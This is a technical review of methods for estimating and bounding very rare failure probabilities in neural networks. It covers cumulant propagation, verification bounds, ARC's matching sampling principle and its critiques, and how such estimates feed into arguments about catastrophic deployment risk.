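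The calculation took about as much compute as N = 5,695 samples. At probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, about 100 times lower than 1/N, its relative root mean squared error was under 30%. Naive sampling with 5,695 samples would have an error of about 1,000% at those probabilities, and it would need around 6 million samples, some 1,100 times as many, to reach 30%.

The comparison included two methods that use samples more cleverly. One fits a Gaussian to the sampled mean and variance of the value that the threshold applies to. The other also uses the sampled third cumulant. Once the probability fell below 1/N, the ranking from best to worst was:

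1. cumulant propagation
2. sampling with the third cumulant
3. sampling with a Gaussian fit
4. always answering zero
5. naive sampling.

The third cumulant therefore helps, and computing it from the weights works better than estimating it from samples. The Gaussian fit did about equally well whether its mean and variance came from samples or from the weights, which suggests that its main weakness is that it leaves out the higher cumulants.

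A sampled third cumulant is not accurate enough. With 5,695 samples from a nearly Gaussian quantity, the estimated skewness has a standard error of √(6/5,695), or about 0.03. At five standard deviations, an error of that size changes the tail probability by about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is two thirds of the Gaussian estimate.

Cumulant propagation beat every baseline down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. Below that, no method clearly beat an estimate of zero. This may be because, as in the Edgeworth example, a fixed number of corrections to a Gaussian becomes less accurate as the threshold moves outwards. The method's useful range therefore stops short of one in a billion, even for random networks, which are its most favourable case.

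### Training a network on the estimate

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer can use it for training. Wu and colleagues tried this in what they call mechanistic distillation. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. This version is mechanistic because the estimate comes from the network's weights and structure instead of from samples.

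The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, each with 4 hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as halves of one larger network that receives the same input twice, and ran covariance propagation through the whole. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the loss follows from

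E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

They compared 256 steps of this training with 256 steps of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 36 inputs so that each step used about the same amount of compute. Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient.

One possible reason is that the mechanistic estimate has no random noise, but its bias can push the weights in the same direction step after step. The sampled estimate is noisy but right on average, so its errors partly cancel. Over 256 steps, independent random errors of size 1 would add up to about 16, while a constant error of size 1 would add up to 256. Wu and colleagues also point out that the method's accuracy is only well supported for random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as training begins.

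The experiment shows that this kind of training is possible, but it doesn't test the main reason for wanting it, because the loss included no rare events with very large penalties. Ordinary training is weakest on those events.

### From random weights to trained weights

Everything above relies on departures from a Gaussian being small and the lowest-order ones mattering most. This holds for wide random networks, but training can change it. Suppose 20 neurons each output +1 or −1, any 19 of them behave like independent coin flips, and the last one always makes the product of all 20 equal to +1. Every joint cumulant of fewer than 20 different neurons is zero, so an algorithm that stops at the third or fourth order will treat all 20 as independent. It will estimate a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ that exactly 19 are positive, which is actually impossible. A random network is very unlikely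 to contain such a pattern, but training might produce one if it lowered the loss.

Raising K to 20 is impractical because each additional order multiplies the computation by about n. In its companion post, ARC instead suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order departures to track, and updating that advice at every training step. The advice might be a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC adds that this version probably does not work quite as stated.

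Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues had already used means and covariances, the first two cumulants, to train small models. Describing the tail of a trained network is harder, and even average behaviour is difficult to estimate this way. One model in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of very small trained models, has only 432 parameters, yet ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough for a mechanistic estimate to match the performance of sampling on it.

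## Bounds that are guaranteed to hold

Cumulant propagation gives no guarantee for an individual network, so an estimate of 10⁻⁶ doesn't rule out a true probability of 10⁻³, whereas a guaranteed upper bound of 10⁻⁶ does. The 3/N limit from naive sampling is a weaker guarantee, because it holds only with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a method "sound" if its proofs are always valid and "probably sound" if they are valid with a chosen probability.

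A guaranteed bound can still be too loose to be useful, such as the bound that a probability is at most 1. A bound's practical usefulness depends on how tight it is and how much computation it takes.

### A bound from the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality uses only the output's mean μ and variance σ². For any t above zero,

Pr[output ≥ μ + t] ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

The proof uses the quantity (output − μ + c)²/(t + c)², where c ≥ 0 is a constant. This quantity is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the output reaches μ + t, so its average is at least the probability of that event. The average equals (σ² + c²)/(t + c)². Setting c = σ²/t minimizes it and gives the formula.

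For the two-neuron network with threshold 4, t is 3.2 and the variance is 0.682, so the bound is 0.682/(0.682 + 10.25), or about 0.062. The true probability is 0.0024. The mean and variance alone can't give a better bound, because the quantity in the earlier example has the same mean and variance and reaches 4 with probability 0.062.

The bound shrinks only with the inverse square of the threshold's distance from the mean, so proving that a probability is at most 10⁻⁹ would require a threshold about 31,600 standard deviations above the mean. The guarantee also requires the exact mean and variance, or proven limits on them. Covariance propagation only approximates these for a deep network, so putting its values into the formula gives only an estimate.

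### A bound from the steepest slope

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. When the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, a result called Gaussian concentration gives

Pr[output ≥ μ + t] ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)),

however many inputs there are. The output of the two-neuron network rises fastest when both inputs are positive and increase equally, which gives L = √2.

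| Distance above the mean | True probability | Cantelli | Gaussian concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (threshold 4) | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.062 | 0.077 |
| 7.2 (threshold 8) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.013 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8.0 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.011 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Gaussian concentration gives a slightly worse bound at threshold 4 but a far better one at higher thresholds. It guarantees a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ at a threshold of about 9.9, while the true probability falls to that level at about 8.5.

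This works well because the exact L is known. For a deep network, the simplest way to bound L is to multiply together the most that each layer's weights can stretch a vector, since a ReLU never stretches anything. The product is usually much too large, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. In a wide random network whose weights have variance 2/n, each layer can stretch a vector by up to about 2.83, which gives a bound of about 4,100 over eight layers, but an ordinary small change in the input keeps roughly the same length from layer to layer.

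Overestimating L weakens the bound sharply because L is squared in the exponent. If the true constant gives a bound of 10⁻⁹, an estimate twice as large gives 0.0056, and one ten times as large gives 0.81. Even the exact constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be where inputs almost never fall. Weng, Chen and colleagues noted in *PROVEN* (2018) that robustness guarantees computed from the weights alone can be trivially loose, or apply only to networks with one or two hidden layers.

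### Dividing the input space into boxes

Branch and bound gets tighter results by examining the network one region at a time:

1. Start with one box that contains the whole input space.
2. Calculate limits on the output over the box. Mark the box safe if the target event can't happen in it, unsafe if the event always happens, and undecided otherwise.
3. Add up the probabilities of the unsafe boxes to get a lower bound on the event's probability. Add the undecided boxes to get an upper bound.
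4. Split the undecided box with the highest probability and return to step 2.

If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, so step 3 is easy.

Cutting both axes at 2 divides the input space of the two-neuron network with threshold 4 into four boxes. If both inputs are at most 2, the output is at most 4, so the box is safe. If both inputs are above 2, the output is above 4, so the box is unsafe. The unsafe box has probability Q(2)², or 0.00052. The other two boxes, where only one input is above 2, are undecided. The event's probability is therefore between 0.00052 and 0.045.

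Next, we cut the undecided box with x₁ above 2 into four pieces, at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0. The two pieces with x₁ above 4 are unsafe. The piece with x₁ between 2 and 4 and x₂ below 0 is safe, because the output there equals x₁. In the last piece, where x₂ is between 0 and 2, the output can be anything from 2 to 6, so that piece stays undecided. The mirror-image box works the same way. The last two rounds in the table cut every undecided box into four equal squares.

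| Round | Undecided boxes left | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00052 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00058 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.00094 | 0.0077 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0014 | 0.0042 |

After four rounds, the upper bound is less than twice the true probability. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary where the output equals 4. With two inputs this boundary is a line, so halving each box's sides doubles the number of boxes needed to cover it. With d inputs, halving the sides multiplies that number by about 2^(d−1), which is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine.

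### Limits on the output over a box

The example used interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. It gives the exact range for this network, but in deeper ones its range becomes wider than the true range because it doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both equal x, and x is between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

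Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron above and below by a weighted sum of the inputs, so the two copies of x cancel. It loses accuracy only at ReLUs whose input could have either sign. For example, if z is between −1 and 1, the method's upper bound on ReLU(z) is (z + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at z = 0. Shrinking the boxes leaves fewer of these ReLUs, so the bounds tighten. Most recent verifiers use a version of this method called CROWN.

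Weng and colleagues apply linear bounds once, without any splitting. They add random noise to an image and consider the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class. Linear propagation gives a weighted sum of the pixels that is never higher than the margin. If this sum has mean m and weights w, and the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

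Pr[margin ≤ 0] ≤ exp(−m²/(2ε²‖w‖²)),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. This takes hardly more work than checking the worst case. By allowing a failure probability of 0.01% instead of zero, Weng and colleagues could certify 79% more noise for a network with two layers of 20 neurons, but only 16% more for one with five layers of 2,048. They describe the result as 99.99% confidence, but the figure is a bound on the probability over the noise, not a statement about a sample.

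### Choosing where to split

Boetius and colleagues combine CROWN with the box-splitting procedure. Their main test uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for steering uncrewed aircraft away from collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The safety property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when another aircraft is distant and much slower.

An evaluator can stop branch and bound at any time and still have valid bounds. For one network with uniformly distributed inputs, the bounds on the violation probability were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, 0.61% and 2.26% after a minute, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The exact value is 1.43%, which an exact counting program took almost nine hours to find on more powerful hardware.

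The number of inputs limited the method more than the size of the network did. In a benchmark based on US census data, the method finished in under half an hour with seven input variables but did not finish within the one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, it took about as long for a layer of 10,000 neurons as for a layer of ten. The larger networks were no better at the task, though, so their boundaries may not have been more complicated.

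Li and colleagues try to place the cuts along the boundary. They run the network on sample inputs from an undecided box, keep mostly those whose outputs are close to the threshold, and fit a regression tree, a standard method for dividing a space into boxes with similar values. CROWN then checks each box, so the samples affect the method's speed but not the validity of its bounds. The method gave tighter bounds than ProbStar, an earlier verifier, on all nine ACAS Xu networks tested. It also beat a basic version of branch and bound that always cuts the longest side, but Boetius and colleagues use a better rule.

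Wang and Tsiotras found that their neuron splitting works better than box splitting when there are many inputs. They tested whether image classifiers kept the right answer with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. On handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the better version of their method settled 57% of cases within two minutes each. The methods of Weng and colleagues and of Boetius and colleagues each settled 7%. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, box splitting settled 92% of cases, compared with 48% for neuron splitting.

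Splitting on neurons produces regions that are not boxes, and their probabilities have no simple formula in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated these probabilities by sampling. Their theory gives guaranteed bounds, but their experimental results hold only with a stated confidence, which was above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

### Why exact counting is hard

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the exact version of the problem, which is to count the inputs on a fine grid that violate a property. Its algorithm uses a standard verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any violations and any safe inputs, and splits the box if it contains both. In a small example with two input variables, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points (87.7%) are violations.

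They proved that this counting problem is #P-complete. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem in a large class of counting problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The proof uses a network that checks whether its inputs satisfy a logical formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1, "a or b or c" equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), and "all m conditions hold" equals ReLU(sum of the conditions − m + 1). If the inputs are n fair coin flips, the probability that the network outputs 1 is the number of ways to satisfy the formula divided by 2ⁿ, so calculating it exactly also counts the solutions.

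Guaranteeing even a rough answer can be just as hard. A formula with 30 variables and a single solution gives a probability of 2⁻³⁰ (about 10⁻⁹). Any method guaranteed to be within a factor of ten could distinguish this from zero, and so could determine whether a formula has a solution. With hundreds of variables, this problem is famously hard in the worst case. But Boetius and colleagues point out that worst-case hardness does not determine which problems can be solved in practice.

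Marzari and colleagues also offer a faster method, CountingProVe, whose bounds hold with high probability rather than certainty. It repeatedly cuts the input space in two and keeps a random half until it can count the unsafe inputs that remain, then scales the count back up. The scaled count is correct on average, so it exceeds the true count by a factor of 2^β or more with probability at most 2^(−β). Dividing by 2^β and taking the lowest result from t runs gives a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most 2^(−βt). They used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which makes this probability less than 1%. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the unsafe ones.

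### Whether proofs can reach one in a billion

The table compares the main results. A gap is the distance between the lower and upper bounds, in percentage points.

| Method | Network | Inputs | Time per case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 5 layers of 2,048 | 3,072 | Little more than a worst-case check | Failure probability at most 0.01% for small noise |
| Boetius and colleagues | 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 1 hour | Gap of 0.2 to 0.6 |
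| Marzari and colleagues, exact | 2 layers of 32 | 2 | 3 to 4 hours | Exact; unfinished after 24 hours with 5 inputs |
| Marzari and colleagues, CountingProVe | 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 4 hours | Gap of 2.4 to 4.6, with 99% confidence |
| Wang and Tsiotras | 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | Up to 2 minutes | Settled 57% of cases at a 5% failure threshold |
| Li and colleagues | 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 1 to 6 minutes | Gap of 1.5 to 7.6 |
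| Li and colleagues | 5 layers of 20 | 9 | 13 to 34 seconds | Gap of 8 to 65 |

None of these results is close to 10⁻⁹. Proving a bound that small by splitting requires the undecided boxes to have a total probability below 10⁻⁹. In the two-neuron example, this total roughly halves each time the number of boxes doubles, so reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about 21 more rounds and 20 million boxes. With five inputs, halving it that many times would multiply the number of boxes by about 10²⁵.

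The experiments also used shortcuts that don't work for such small probabilities. Li and colleagues stopped splitting ACAS Xu boxes once their probability was below 10⁻⁵. Wang and Tsiotras used naive sampling, which would rarely hit a region with probability 10⁻⁹. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors for later work, but these matter too. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a program that subtracts the safe probability from 1 cannot resolve 10⁻⁹.

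Proofs can establish failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ when the network is safe by a wide margin. Suppose a network has five independent Gaussian inputs, and a verifier proves that it never fails while every input is within 6.5 standard deviations of its mean. At least one input falls outside that range with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the network fails with at most that probability. For bounded noise, the bound given by Weng and colleagues also falls quickly. It drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ when the ratio m/(ε‖w‖) becomes 1.5 times as large, so a moderate reduction in the noise might be enough. For Gaussian noise, their linear bounds cover a limited region, and their rule requires only 99.7% of the noise to fall inside it. Proofs are difficult when a network does fail, but very rarely, because the verifier then has to separate the failures from the safe inputs around them.

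### Small safety-critical controllers

Verification researchers can reply that language models are not their main target. A collision-avoidance controller has a few inputs with physical meanings, engineers can define an unsafe output exactly, and a failure could kill people. Boetius and colleagues argue that guaranteed bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in such settings, and give medicine, driving and flight as examples. Sometimes the probability of a violation is zero. Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate the property described above, so the other 11 never do.

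Even a loose bound can be useful, because branch and bound also shows where the failures may be. Marzari and colleagues suggest shielding, which means blocking unsafe actions on the inputs known to cause them. An engineer could go further and hand control to a simple backup system in every box that is unsafe or undecided. For one ACAS Xu network, Li and colleagues proved that boxes containing 98.5% of the input probability are safe, so the backup would take over at most 1.5% of the time. The network would never be in control on an input where it might violate the property, so if the backup is safe, the gap between the bounds reduces performance but not safety.

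The same approach would not work for a language model. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible 30-token prompts with the vocabulary that Wu and Hilton used. If the verifier could prove nothing about most of them, the backup would have to handle almost every prompt.

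## Whether analysing a network can always match sampling it

No method that reasons from all of a network's weights has yet matched sampling on a trained language model. ARC nevertheless conjectures that there is always a method that can. *Competing with sampling* proposes this as the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an evaluator who has a short explanation of a network's structure can reason from that structure at least as well as she can sample, in the same time, whenever she wants to estimate something that could be estimated by running the network on random inputs.

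### The formal statement

Let M be an architecture, θ a setting of its weights, and M_θ(x) the output on an input x of random bits. The aim is to estimate the average output, E[M_θ(x)]. If the output is 1 when the target event occurs and 0 otherwise, this average is the event's probability. ARC's first version of the principle is as follows:

For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0, G(θ, π, ε)

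1. runs in time at most a constant times Time(M_θ)/ε²,
2. has a squared error of at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)], and
3. is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, then 1/ε² is 10,000. Clause 1 gives the estimator roughly the time that 10,000 runs of the network would take. Clause 2 limits its squared error to the output's variance divided by 10,000, which is the average squared error of naive sampling with that many runs.

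One estimator has to work for every setting of an architecture's weights, including settings chosen to be difficult. Only the explanation can change from one network to the next. It would be a string in some formal language, and people need not be able to read it. It may be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible.

### What "mechanistic" means

Naive sampling already satisfies clauses 1 and 2, so only clause 3, which requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", demands anything more. ARC has no formal definition of that term. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

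In ARC's example, an explanation suggests an average output of 0 and says nothing else about the network. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because no known structure in the network justifies extending the pattern to the other inputs. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator cannot produce an estimate of 1 without it.

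Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives an example from number theory. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1, their total is 40, and sampling estimates the average score of all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator treats the scores as unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected total of the unchecked scores is therefore zero, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores do behave this way, the true average is typically around 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is over a thousand times closer to it than the sampling estimate.

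A mechanistic estimator may therefore choose at random which cases to examine, but it may not treat them as representative. Winer applies the same rule to every component of a network and to any object calculated from the network. He also says that ARC lacks a clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That may be true, but nobody can prove or refute the principle until the word is defined. The missing definition also weakens the suggestion in Hilton's talk that the principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

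### The argument for the principle

The argument starts from a default described in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which is to assume that a network has no structure and revise the estimate when someone points some out. It also needs three premises.

1. If the true average differs from the default estimate by more than chance can explain, some structure in the network causes the difference.
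2. That structure has a short description.
3. An estimator that has this description need do no worse than sampling, because only patternless detail remains. It can calculate as much of that detail as time allows and use the default for the rest.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. The default estimate of its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. If the outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.5, so by premise 1 the 0.01 gap must have a cause.

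The cause might be that the circuit uses the same bit in several places. For example, "(a and b) and (b and c)" outputs 1 on one input in eight, but treating the two brackets as independent gives an estimate of one in sixteen. We can use an explanation that includes the repeated b to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first 10 bits. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and the average of 1,024 coin flips typically misses 0.5 by about 0.016, so 0.49 is not surprising. The explanation only needs to be that the other 90 bits don't affect the output. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 patterns of the first 10 bits and get the exact average, whereas 10,000 random runs would typically be off by 0.005.

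Suppose the mechanistic estimator has time to evaluate only m of the 1,024 patterns and counts each of the others as 0.5. Averaged over random circuits of this kind, its mean squared error is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), compared with 1/(4m) for sampling. Its advantage over sampling is smallest at m = 512, where its typical error is 0.011, half of sampling's 0.022. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only to match sampling in general.

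This example supports premise 3 well but provides little evidence about premise 2, because "only the first 10 bits matter" is an unusually simple explanation. The structure of a trained network could be much harder to describe.

### Two repairs to the statement

The first version has a loophole. The explanation could simply state the average output, and the estimator could repeat it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator now has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, using an explanation that does not depend on c. Clause 2 becomes

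E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If c has 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible questions. An explanation the size of a million-weight network is too small to store all the answers, so it has to describe something that helps with most of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and no estimator could handle the worst program without an explanation of that program.

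Even the repaired version is only a claim that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) within a constant multiple of the training time. The seed fixes every random choice in training, so E can follow training step by step and record structure as it forms. If E takes as long as T, the developer pays twice as much for the model, which ARC would consider a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

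The estimator does not check the explanation it is given. For example, training might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output is unusual by luck. The explaining algorithm can report the unusual average because it followed the search, but it may have no short proof of it. ARC says that a version with checkable explanations would have to let the estimator run longer by a factor equal to the length of θ, which is a billion for a network with a billion weights.

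### A weak demand for rare events

Matching sampling is a low standard when an event is too rare for sampling to estimate well. If the event's probability is below about 1/N, answering zero has a lower mean squared error than N random runs. An estimator allowed as much time as 10,000 runs could therefore meet the accuracy requirement for every one-in-a-billion event by answering zero. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a lock that opens on a single combination.

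So the principle could be true without making low probability estimation possible. ARC also relies on the hope that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, as in its example of three independent conditions. This is plausible but does not follow from the principle.

### Results on random problems

ARC has tested the idea mainly on problems with random parameters, including the wide random networks in its cumulant propagation work. In another of these problems, k random vectors define k halfspaces, and the aim is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies in all of them. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. The probability averages 2⁻ᵏ over the choice of vectors, or about one in a billion for k = 30, but the task is to estimate it for the particular vectors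 given.

The estimator starts with the constant polynomial 1 and adds one halfspace at a time. At each step it multiplies its current polynomial by a function that is 1 inside the new halfspace and 0 outside, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. It can calculate the final polynomial's average exactly. In n dimensions, the maximum degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so a larger budget allows a higher-degree polynomial.

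ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends this approach to random logical formulas. Each formula consists of many clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the estimator approximates the fraction of true/false assignments for which all the clauses hold. A random assignment satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, so treating 100 clauses as independent gives an estimate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The estimator improves on this by tracking the most useful information about how the clauses interact. ARC reports that its methods for halfspaces and formulas match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors in the running time.

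Results for matrix permanents are mixed. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum with one term for each way of choosing n entries with no two in the same row or column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries. If the entries are random and equal to +1 or −1, ARC calls the problem trivial, because any two terms are uncorrelated. The average of all n! terms has a typical size of 1/√(n!), which is about 0.0005 for n = 10. Estimating this average from 10,000 randomly chosen terms gives a typical error of 0.01, so an estimate of zero is about 20 times more accurate. When the entries are 0 or 1, the terms are correlated, and ARC's method still performs much worse than sampling.

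None of these problems involves learned weights, so the estimators need no explanation. They are evidence for premise 3 but do not test whether trained structure has a short description. ARC's first serious attempt to test that used networks with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and a trained second layer. Cumulant propagation may discard the terms that matter most in a trained network, so ARC instead writes the value before the final activation function as a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation supplies tables of the polynomial's coefficients, and the cumulants of the value are infinite sums built from these tables. In 2025 ARC believed it could learn the tables alongside training, but it had only partly solved how to compute the sums efficiently.

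### The no-coincidence conjecture

A separate conjecture from ARC turns the first two premises into a precise question. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, describe it for random reversible circuits, which permute the set of 3n-bit strings. A circuit has the relevant property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each would normally have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output. The probability that a random circuit has the property is therefore about e^(−2ⁿ), which is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

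The conjecture says that there is a fast verifier that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. This is weaker than requiring proofs, because the verifier may be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, it is evidence that very unlikely behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, some circuits behave in extraordinary ways for no reason that anyone could efficiently check, and trained networks might contain such circuits.

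Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version for neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that wide, deep random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU fails the second because its average is positive. With their scaling of the weights, the correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs is 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 0.399 from the ReLU makes its average zero, and a small correlation then shrinks by about 27% per layer. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth.

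Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture for tanh networks concerns the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives n negative outputs. As written, this property does not look rare. If the outputs are close to independent, each input gives n negative outputs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a network has one such input on average, and about 37% of networks have none. The conjecture would require all of those networks to have an acceptable explanation, but it also requires 99% of networks to have no such explanation. Asking about only half of the outputs would probably fix this. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

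### Whether explanations exist and can be found

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is the most detailed critique, written by a former ARC researcher who doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation. His most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.

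His greater concern is with facts that a network learned from data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. Any explanation of the network has to include some facts like this without explaining them. But if it also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" as an unexplained fact about the data, it is useless for safety. It also shouldn't explain too much. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity, and an algorithm for finding explanations could use all its compute on physics if it tried to connect the two. In 2025 ARC had no clear rule for where to stop.

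ARC gave a firmer answer in a 2026 reply posted under the critique. An explanation must now account for everything purely computational, and may take as given only facts about an unknown input distribution. For instance, it should let an estimator predict, more accurately than playing the games would, how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. ARC would prefer simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply makes the goal clearer and easier to test, but ARC concedes that the plan is now more ambitious. The method for separating facts about data from facts about computation remains untested.

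A short explanation may also be too slow to use. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games. The rules, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the training. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

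Cryptography limits what anyone can recover from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Someone could in principle scramble a network in the same way. This is compatible with the main principle, because an explanation could still describe the original program, but the explaining algorithm may need access to training from the start. Matolcsi points out that a company building on a model it has already trained might therefore have to train a new one from scratch.

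Matolcsi gives the full plan a roughly 0% chance of success, though he admits that he rounds down partly because, given the stakes, he would feel obliged to work on it if he gave any higher figure. He recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he rejoined as executive director, Christiano (2026) thinks it "very likely" that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is practical at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

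No test on a trained network has yet succeeded. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In the discussion under Christiano's post, ARC says it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks. One reader claims to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights, and to have matched a sampled accuracy to six decimal places. The code is private, and so close a match would be surprising unless both figures came from the same inputs. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

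## From a tail probability to a judgement about catastrophic risk

Even a perfect estimator would give only the probability of one defined event under one chosen input distribution. A developer who wants to conclude that a model is safe to deploy needs further assumptions. The fullest version of the safety argument is in a 2024 essay, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The argument needs five premises:

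1. Some outputs are unacceptable even once.
2. A deployed model receives far more inputs than its developer can test, and different ones.
3. The developer can specify an input distribution that gives every deployment input some probability, however small.
4. A catastrophe detector can label the model's outputs.
5. The estimate is accurate at the probabilities that matter.

If all five hold, the developer can measure the risk before deployment and train the model to reduce it.

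The essay calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. The essay's main example is an engineering assistant that must never suggest building a doomsday device.

### The chance of a catastrophe in deployment

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe under the test distribution D, and suppose that deployment makes no input more than r times as likely as D does. Each catastrophic input then has at most r times its test probability, so the chance of a catastrophe in one use is at most rp. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T uses is at most the sum of the chances for each use:

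Pr[at least one catastrophe in T uses] ≤ T r p.

The uses do not have to be independent, but the limit r has to hold for every one of them.

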